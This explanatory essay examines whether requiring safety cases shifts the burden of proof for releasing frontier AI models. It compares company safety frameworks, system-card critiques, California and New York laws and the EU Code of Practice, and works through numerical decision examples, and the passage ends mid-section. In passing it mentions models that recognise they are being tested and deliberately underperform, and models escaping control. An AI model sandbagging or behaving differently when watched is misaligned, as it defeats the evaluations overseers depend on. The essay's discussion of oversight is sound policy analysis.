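# Requiring developers to argue that a frontier AI model is safe: does it raise the bar for release?

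## Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that using a system in a particular setting would be safe enough. Advocates of requiring one for each frontier AI model (the most capable general-purpose systems) say this would reverse the burden of proof. Today, they say, a developer can release a model unless someone shows it to be dangerous. Under the requirement, the developer would first have to show that the model is safe.

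The two arrangements differ only when the tests leave room for doubt. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's possible use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in cyberattacks and in manipulation, as well as the risk that people lose control of it. Google also examined whether the model might recognise when it was being tested on weapons and underperform on purpose.

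In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model of the same class ready for launch, but its biological-weapons tests were inconclusive. Volunteers with no laboratory training planned an experiment somewhat better with the model's help than without it, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the gap. On written tests, the model scored just below the level that the developer treats as dangerous. Testers found a few signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested, so its true ability may be higher. Nobody has shown whether the model would help a novice build a weapon. More testing would take months and might not settle the question.

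The developer releases this model under a default-release rule, which is to release a model unless someone shows that it is too dangerous. Given the same test results, the developer holds it back under a proof-first rule, which is to wait until someone shows that the model is safe enough.

### A rule for unsettled questions

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the question. Underwood (1977), analysing criminal trials in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, gives the burden a location and a weight. The location is the side that loses if the burden is not met, which in an American criminal trial is usually the prosecution. The weight, more commonly called the standard of proof, is how persuasive the evidence must be. For the prosecution, the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

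Underwood finds the image of carrying a burden misleading and suggests picturing a zone of cases that are too close to call. The standard of proof sets the width of the zone, and the side with the burden loses the cases inside it. Requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt makes the zone very wide, because the jury must acquit both when the evidence is evenly balanced and when it leans towards guilt without being overwhelming. An acquittal can therefore mean that the jury thought the defendant innocent, or only that the prosecution had not done enough. Likewise, the release of the invented model under a default-release rule would not mean that anyone had found it safe, and its refusal under a proof-first rule would not mean that anyone had found it dangerous.

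Shifting the burden of proof affects more decisions when the zone of uncertainty is wide. If testers could nearly always tell a safe model from a dangerous one, few decisions would fall in that zone, and it would hardly matter who bore the burden. Tests of frontier models are new and people dispute what they measure, so who bears the burden may settle a large share of decisions.

A trial also imposes a burden of producing evidence, which is easy to confuse with the burden of persuasion. The side that bears it loses an issue if it offers no evidence, or too little for the issue to be worth arguing. The two burdens can fall on opposite sides. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a defendant who claims to have acted under duress must produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then persuade the jury that the claim fails.

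Courts can also place the burden of proof differently for different issues in the same trial. Underwood lists states that made defendants prove self-defence or insanity while the prosecution had to prove the rest. A rule for releasing AI models could similarly make developers prove safety for some risks, such as biological weapons, and make critics prove danger for others, such as manipulation.

### The four parts of a safety case

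Safety engineers used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. Their formal use began in the United Kingdom and has since spread to fields as different as healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) repeats the standard definition, which calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. A safety case can be very long, and engineers are supposed to maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system.

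In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, adapted the method to frontier models. They divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and filled in each part for an imaginary model. This example was an illustration, and they did not claim that such a case would be sound.

The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters, and its developer trained it with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone with a free online account can use it, while a second AI system watches for misuse and alerts a member of staff. The scope also includes assumptions about how much the model will improve. These allow for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and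 work in steps, plus a margin for further training. Once the model improves beyond these allowances, the developer must write a new case.

The objectives define "safe enough" in terms a reader can check. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, or substitutes such as a capability threshold.

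The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence. An author breaks the main claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and says how confident the developer is in each. The sketch uses an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tried. To support this, the sketch defines a set of red lines, each marking a dangerous capability, and claims for each one that the model has not crossed it. An author could instead argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but that the alternatives still lacked established methods. They also expected inability arguments to stop holding as models improved.

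The evidence is whatever supports the claims at the bottom of the structure. For the imaginary model, it includes test results and the script that produced them, a report by outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave, a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities, and a record of the expert consultation that set the red lines.

That last item matters more than its place in the list suggests. Showing that a model fails at a task in a capability test does not by itself show that the yearly chance of a thousand deaths is below one in ten million. The author has to argue for that further claim, and in the sketch most of the argument rests on the judgement of the experts who decided where the red lines should go. A developer's safety framework, its standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each danger threshold, may already contain such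 lines. But according to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

A safety case differs from a file of test results or a checklist of good practice because it must argue that the model is safe. A developer could run every recommended test and record each one accurately without establishing that the model is safe.

A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer, so gaps in the argument count against the developer. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case has to start from the premise that "the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments are made to the contrary". For the invented model, the developer would have to explain why a score just under the danger level is low enough, why a small trial with volunteers deserves any weight, and why the signs that the model recognised its tests do not spoil the results.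 If the developer has no good answer to one of these, the case fails, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

### Production, review and decision

The premise is a convention for reading arguments. Whether it keeps any model off the market depends on how people use the safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe three steps: the developer produces the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the reviewed case goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the company's leadership or a regulator.

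A reviewer of a safety case checks whether the smaller claims, if true, imply the main one, and whether the evidence supports those smaller claims. The reviewer also has to judge whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable and, where the developer chose its own objectives, whether those objectives are the right ones. The reviewer needs to check some of the evidence firsthand, for instance by rerunning a few of the tests.

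The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes the process as a loop in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for faults and either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases were, for the time being, most useful for decisions inside companies.

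One company can carry out all three steps. Buhl and colleagues outline a process in which one team writes the case, another evaluates and approves it, and senior management decides. At the other extreme, a regulator can both review the case and make the decision, as when it must approve a safety case before granting a licence.

An intermediate arrangement would require safety cases without making developers prove that their models are safe. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could begin by making developers submit safety cases while it has no formal power to penalise them or restrict a release, so that officials gain experience before they take on stronger powers. In criminal trial terms, the developer would have a burden of producing evidence but no burden of persuasion. It would have to submit a safety case to comply, but even a poor argument would be enough, and the model could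 go out on the planned day. The rule for release would therefore still be default-release, even if the safety case started from the presumption that the model is unsafe.

### Where the claim came from

The idea of reversing the burden of proof took shape in an argument about testing. By 2023, some people in AI safety were content for a company to release a model if outside evaluators could find nothing wrong with it. Others objected that this left the evaluators to prove danger and treated their failure to find any as evidence of safety. They wanted developers to provide evidence of safety and a government body to review it. Sceptics replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like for a frontier model, so demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt amounted to banning development. Some people who shared the aim preferred to speak of a "burden of evidence" because they doubted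 that anyone could offer proof.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, turned the demand into a proposal for regulation. Companies that build or deploy high-risk AI would have to present an affirmative safety case, meaning "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds". The proposal follows the practice of mature high-risk industries, where "the burden of proof is on the developer or manufacturer". Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set the threshold for each. One illustrative threshold is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings, how the developer trained it, and company practices such as information security.

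The proposal shifts the burden of proof to developers, sets a standard of proof, and requires them to persuade a regulator. Much of its force comes from that combination. A regulator that required developers to show only that a model was more likely safe than not would also place the burden on them, but it would approve many models that a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would stop.

Buhl and colleagues made a more modest case later in 2024. Besides the premise that a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, they gave a practical reason for relying on developers. Companies know more about their models than regulators do, so it is efficient to "place the burden on developers to identify adequate safety practices". That burden is the work of finding out which precautions are sufficient, which is a separate matter from who loses if nobody can tell. Underwood had warned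 against confusing the two, pointing out that how hard a party works is legally irrelevant and that evidence from either side can satisfy the burden of proof. A government could give developers all the work without changing the default-release rule.

These texts are part of the history of the idea and don't show how developers release models now. The sceptics' objection has held up better than might have been expected, because researchers who favour safety cases concede much of it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems. They listed open problems as basic as how to phrase the top-level claim and how far to rely on capability tests. If that is right, a strict proof-first rule would stop every frontier release until those problems were solved. A rule that allowed releases before then would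 have to accept less than a full case, and someone would have to set that lower standard.

A requirement to write safety cases can therefore demand a lot or almost nothing, depending on its default, standard, author, reviewer and decider. The default is what happens to the model when the argument fails or nobody can tell whether it succeeds. The standard is how strong the argument has to be. The author is normally the developer, which has the best information but also a product to sell, and critics have long held that writing a safety case biases the writer towards finding the system safe. The reviewer checks the argument and may or may not have the power to delay the release. The decider accepts the argument, and that acceptance puts the model into use. Lawmakers could reverse the default and still let the developer set the standard, write the safety case, review it and accept it.

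## What decides whether a frontier model is released today

Under the American state laws and European Union rules in force at the end of 2026, a developer can launch a frontier model without official permission. The developer decides, usually by following a safety framework it wrote itself. It is free to release a model until tests show that the model has crossed a danger threshold. After that, most frameworks require the developer to hold the model back until its safeguards are good enough.

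### From capability tests to launch

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had introduced the idea in 2023, and twenty companies had since agreed to publish a framework. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic has replaced the version METR quoted), but most of the frameworks set out the same sequence of steps.

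A developer first chooses which risks to track. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also tracks harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Meta lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A risk missing from the list has no threshold, so the framework gives no reason to hold a model back over it, and the developer can release the model without anyone having checked for it.

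All of the twelve companies except Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set capability thresholds for the risks they track. Most thresholds describe something a person could do with the model's help. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

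Developers cannot observe such an outcome directly in a test, so they give the model written questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems or hacking exercises, and sometimes compare how volunteers perform with and without it. Then they judge whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. Seven of the companies also committed to drawing out a model's full ability during testing, which specialists call elicitation. If testers do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is.

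When a developer compares test results with a threshold, an unclear result can lead to release. Amazon committed to applying safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so inconclusive evaluations don't trigger the commitment. Under this wording, the hypothetical model with inconclusive biological-weapons tests could be released with no extra safeguards. OpenAI's wording is less one-sided because its rule covers models that "reach" the High threshold, without specifying how sure the company has to be.

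Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof shifts to showing that the model is safe. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at the High level until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks include some condition for halting deployment, and eight include one for halting development. Under OpenAI's rule, a model should stay unreleased if nobody can tell whether its safeguards are good enough. The rule therefore requires proof before release, but it is loose because the company interprets "sufficiently" and its own managers approve the result.

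A developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it only if the developer has been convinced that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. If it is unclear whether the model crosses that threshold, this rule doesn't apply. As models improve and more of them clearly cross thresholds, the stricter rule should cover more releases, even if the law doesn't change.

### The argument in a system card

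When developers launch a model, they usually publish a system card (also called a model card or model report) that describes their safety tests. This gives the public some evidence for the developers' safety claims and lets outsiders examine the test methods, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

A developer that reports its test results in a system card and concludes that the model lacks a dangerous capability is making an inability argument. Developers therefore already argue in public that their models are safe, and a law requiring them to do so would build on existing practice. However, they have often not explained how the test scores support their conclusions.

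Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, looked for that step in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He published his findings in June 2025 as AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

The clearest example is OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI had written that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them over the High threshold. On one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 scored so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, meaning it might soon be unable to measure improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold, without explaining why or what result would have changed its decision.

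Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published scores from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic handled uncertainty in opposite ways for two models it released together. It said Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological-weapons capabilities and applied stronger safeguards. It judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold for such capabilities, but mostly did not explain what its cut-off scores meant or which tests the judgement depended on. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it noted that its models scored below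 the threshold on that benchmark but did not mention the earlier warning.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the companies' arguments about cyberattacks. OpenAI cited its models' limited success at professional-level hacking exercises as evidence that they were safe, yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI did not say what score would have indicated danger. Google's models scored low enough on hacking tests to make its conclusion that they were safe plausible, but Google had not published its thresholds either.

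Some reassuring results were hard to trust because elicitation was poor. Other researchers repeated a set of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the model's score from 5% to 100%. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's reason for believing that was wrong. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later allowed the model several attempts at each task, which a real user would also have, and the score rose to about 0.72.

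Stein-Perlman picked these examples of weak elicitation by hand, and he wrote that public information was too limited for a systematic check. He acknowledged that the companies might have had good reasons for some unexplained choices. His main complaint is that the reports did not establish that the models were safe, which is a weaker claim than that the models were dangerous. Under a strict proof-first rule, it would still have been enough to stop the releases.

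His analysis covers reports from the first half of 2025. In October of that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and still found areas where developers disclosed little. Developers have since released several generations of models, and neither analysis shows whether 2026 reports explain their conclusions better. Some laws have also begun to require developers to publish safety information.

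### California requires disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main safety duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing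 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The developer sets its own thresholds. It does not have to explain why the results justify a release, and officials do not review the report before the release. A system card counts as the report if it contains the listed items, so a card with the gap that Stein-Perlman described could still comply.

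Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for failing to produce a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow its own framework. A misleading statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The act gives no official the power to refuse or delay a release.

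California in effect enforces voluntary promises to prove safety before release, because it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to release models above a threshold until safeguards are sufficient, breaking that promise is unlawful. But this duty doesn't require companies to make such a promise, and a company that has made one can rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

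SB 53 explicitly shifts the burden of proof to the developer in whistleblower cases. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that protected whistleblowing probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. California's lawmakers therefore knew how to write such a rule, but they did not write one for model releases.

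That choice was deliberate. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports may justify stricter rules later, but they do not put the burden of proof on a developer about to launch a model.

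### New York removed its ban on dangerous releases

New York's lawmakers first passed a stronger bill. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. The attorney general could have sought an injunction (a court order to stop) and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

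Even this ban would not have required developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. The bill would have let someone outside the company, the attorney general, sue to stop a release, but in an ordinary civil suit the side that sues must prove its claim. If the evidence had left it unclear whether a risk was unreasonable, the developer could have released the model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

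The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments by the time of release. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonable risk from the list of duties and the injunction from the section on violations. They also lowered penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is stricter than California on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

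No large developer may deploy a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement has to identify only the company, its addresses, its major owners and its contact people, none of which is evidence about the safety of a model. The office can prescribe the form, require further information and make rules under a broad power, so the filing could in time require more than registration details.

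Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with a weak framework could pass. The framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Congress might override these state laws before then, as the White House has urged. Some bills before Congress would let the federal government block a release, but none had become law by early December 2026.

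### The European Union asks for a justification

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to frontier models. The *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, including Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

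A signatory commits to release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it cannot reach that conclusion, it must either add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withhold it. This rule applies to every covered model, including those that have not crossed any danger threshold.

The signatory must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. It must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and describe how it decided to proceed. The report must also include test results, comparisons with human performance where these apply, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. These requirements closely match the scope, objectives, arguments and evidence that Buhl and colleagues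 proposed for a safety case. They also address much of what Stein-Perlman found missing in 2025, though outsiders may see only a summary.

The code requires a safety margin to account for unclear evidence. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave room for tests that underestimated the model, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people get around. The developer of the invented model could release it only by justifying such a narrow margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2025 that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices".

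The signatory, however, chooses the criteria for an acceptable risk, applies them, and decides whether the model has met them. The code requires the signatory to justify the criteria and, in most cases, to make them measurable, but it does not set a maximum level of risk. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, which the signatory can deliver on the day of launch. If the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can promptly send an interim version containing its justification and deliver the full report, which may contain most of the evidence, up to 15 business days after launch.

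The European Commission can act once a model is on the market. Providers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines started only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The proposed Digital Omnibus would delay duties for high-risk AI systems to as late as December 2027, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

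The European Commission can now demand information from a provider and access to its model, and can require the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far above the penalty for a single violation in California or New York. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

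A company that expects the AI Office to read its justification closely has a reason to write a good one and to hold back a model it cannot defend. The strength of that reason depends on the office's capacity to check. When the experts who led the chapter's drafting presented the final code in 2025, they warned that the office needed many more specialists, and they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff. A model that its developer has declared acceptable stays on the market until the Commission intervenes.

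The rules differ more in their default than in who makes the decision to release:

| Rule | What happens if the evidence is unclear | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical safety framework, before the developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold | Usually release | The developer's own capability threshold | The developer |
| Typical safety framework, after that finding | The model waits | Safeguards that the developer considers sufficient | The developer |
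| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Release, unless the developer's own framework forbids it | None for safety; the developer must make the required disclosures and not mislead | The developer; the attorney general can seek penalties afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Release, unless the developer's own framework forbids it | None for safety; the developer must make the required disclosures and not mislead | The developer; the attorney general can seek penalties afterwards |
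| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code of Practice | The model waits | Risks acceptable under the developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | The developer; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model afterwards |

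## What changes when unclear evidence means no release

Whether a proof-first rule is worth having depends on how many models with unclear test results are dangerous, and on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. Nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI, so the figures below are invented to show how they affect the answer.

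### One thousand models

Suppose developers finish 1,000 models, and 100 of them are too dangerous to release, but nobody knows which. Every model goes through the same tests. An alarm means the tests found strong signs of danger, a clear result means they produced good evidence of safety, and an unclear result means they did neither. Of the dangerous models, 50% set off an alarm, 40% get an unclear result and 10% get a clear result. For the safe models, the figures are 5%, 45% and 50%.

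| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 50 | 45 | 52.6% |
| Unclear | 40 | 405 | 9.0% |
| Clear | 10 | 450 | 2.2% |

Under the default-release rule, developers release every model that did not set off an alarm, so they release 50 dangerous models and 855 safe ones. Under the proof-first rule, they release only the models with clear results, which lowers the totals to 10 dangerous and 450 safe.

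Moving to the proof-first rule cuts false releases (models released that are too dangerous) from 50 to 10 and raises false refusals (models held back that are safe enough) from 45 to 450. For each additional dangerous model it stops, the rule holds back about ten more safe ones. The remaining ten dangerous models pass the tests and are released under either rule, so only better tests would stop them.

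Of the 445 models with unclear results in this example, 405 are safe, so holding them all back blocks 405 safe models to stop 40 dangerous ones. An unclear result barely changes the chance that a model is dangerous, which falls from 10% before the tests to 9% after them. The argument for holding such a model back is that 9% may be too large a risk to take, even though the tests found no sign of danger.

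### The cost of each mistake

Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. If a model has a chance p of being dangerous, releasing it brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL. The benefit is larger when

p < B/(B + L).

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. In an example from *How do physicians decide to treat*, a patient with a sore throat should get antibiotics only if a streptococcal infection is likely enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the harm. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* puts this threshold probability at 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit goes to patients who have the disease and the harm to those who don't. Holding back a model is like treating the patient. It prevents a loss of L if the model is dangerous and forgoes a benefit of B if the model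 is safe, so the threshold probability of danger for holding it back is B/(B + L).

If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good (L = 20B), developers should release a model only when its chance of being dangerous is below 4.8%. That chance is 9% after an unclear result and 2.2% after a clear one, so the proof-first rule is right to block models with unclear results. If L = 5B, the cutoff is 16.7%, and developers should release those models too.

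At L = 20B, the default-release rule produces benefits of 855B and losses of 1,000B, so it does worse than releasing nothing. The proof-first rule produces a net benefit of 250B. At L = 5B, default release has the larger net benefit, 605B compared with 400B for proof-first.

The two rules do equally well when L is about ten times B. Once L exceeds 45B, even a clear result leaves too much risk, and developers should release nothing until the tests improve. Someone who thinks one false release could kill many thousands of people may well put L above 45B, in which case changing the default would not be enough.

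People who agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be can still disagree about the rule, because they have different estimates of how common dangerous models are. With the same tests but only 20 dangerous models in 1,000, a model with an unclear result would have a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and default release would be right even at L = 20B. With 300 dangerous models, the chance would be 27.6%, and the proof-first rule would be right even at L = 5B. Much of the argument over the burden of proof may be about this base rate, which testing a single model can't settle.

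The calculation also treats a refusal as permanent. If a developer could settle the question with more testing that took up a quarter of the model's useful life, holding back a safe model would lose only a quarter of B. At L = 5B, L would be 20 times that loss and the cutoff would fall to 4.8%, so waiting would be right. Delay loses more of the benefit when rivals replace models quickly, because a few months can then be most of a model's useful life.

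Releases also differ in how easily developers can undo them. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harm becomes known only after they begin, when stopping them is costly. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, which limits L to the harm done before anyone notices. It cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) other people have downloaded. The same unclear result could justify offering a model as an online service but not publishing its weights.

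Some developers have responded to unclear results by releasing the model with extra safeguards instead of withholding it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High threshold to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4.

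Safeguards make release easier to justify by lowering the expected loss. At L = 20B, safeguards that prevent half the harm reduce L to 10B and raise the cutoff to 9.1%, just enough to allow releasing a model with an unclear result. But someone has to show that the safeguards work that well, and if that evidence is also unclear, the decision again depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### When developers grade their own results

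So far, an impartial grader has sorted the results. Suppose instead that developers grade their own evidence and count a share s of the unclear results as clear, equally often for dangerous and safe models. Under the proof-first rule, they then release 10 + 40s dangerous models. The rule now prevents 50 − (10 + 40s) = 40(1 − s) false releases, compared with 40 under impartial grading, so a share 1 − s of the gain remains.

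If developers grade half of the unclear results as clear, half of the gain remains. If they grade all of them as clear (s = 1), they release 50 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, the same numbers as under the default-release rule, even though they must argue that each model they release is safe.

Generous grading also undoes some of the harm of the stricter rule, because false refusals fall to 450 − 405s. The net value of changing the rule is (1 − s)(40L − 405B). Self-grading moves that value closer to zero without changing its sign, so it weakens the proof-first rule's effect whether that effect is good or bad.

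That holds only if developers are equally likely to pass safe and dangerous models when the results are unclear. A developer knows things about its model that the formal results do not capture, and it might use that knowledge to tell the two apart. If developers passed 80% of the safe models with unclear results but only 20% of the dangerous ones, they would release 774 safe models and 18 dangerous ones. At L = 20B, the net benefit would be 414B, well above the 250B from impartial grading.

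Commercial pressure could have the opposite effect, because the most capable models may be both the most valuable to release and the most dangerous. If developers passed 80% of the dangerous models with unclear results and 40% of the safe ones, they would release 42 dangerous models and 612 safe ones. At L = 20B, the net loss would be 228B, compared with 145B under the default-release rule, so a proof-first rule with grading this skewed would be worse than not having one.

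A developer can grade too generously without being dishonest. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, point out that a firm does not suffer all the damage from a bad product and may not collect all the benefit from a good one. Suppose L = 20B for society, but the developer bears a tenth of the loss and receives half the benefit. The developer's ratio of loss to benefit is then 4 to 1, and its cutoff is 20%. Its managers could honestly estimate the danger at 9%, correctly weigh the consequences for their company, and still release a model that society would want held back.

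Developers also grade their own alarms today, as OpenAI did when it placed o3 below its danger threshold despite strong biology results. A fair comparison of a proof-first rule with a default-release rule should therefore assume that developers grade themselves under both.

Suppose developers treat a fifth of all alarms as merely unclear under either rule. Under default release, they release 60 dangerous models instead of 50. Under the proof-first rule, the extra ten join the unclear group, and developers have to upgrade them a second time before releasing them. If developers grade half of that enlarged group as clear, they release 35 dangerous models, so the proof-first rule prevents 25 false releases. Comparing the 35 with the 50 released under default release when grading is impartial would understate the gain as 15. The share of the gain that survives is still 1 − s, but the gain itself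 is larger.

This calculation leaves out false reassurance. Under a proof-first rule, users and officials may take a release to mean that someone has shown the model to be safe. With impartial grading, 2.2% of released models are dangerous. With entirely generous grading (s = 1) and honest alarms, 5.5% are dangerous, the same as under default release, but people who trust the rule would still expect 2.2%. If they took fewer precautions, each release of a dangerous model would do more harm, and a proof-first rule with such generous grading could do worse than default release.

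### Who has a reason to look

The example also assumes that every developer runs the same tests under either rule. In practice, the rule affects how much a developer gains or loses by testing.

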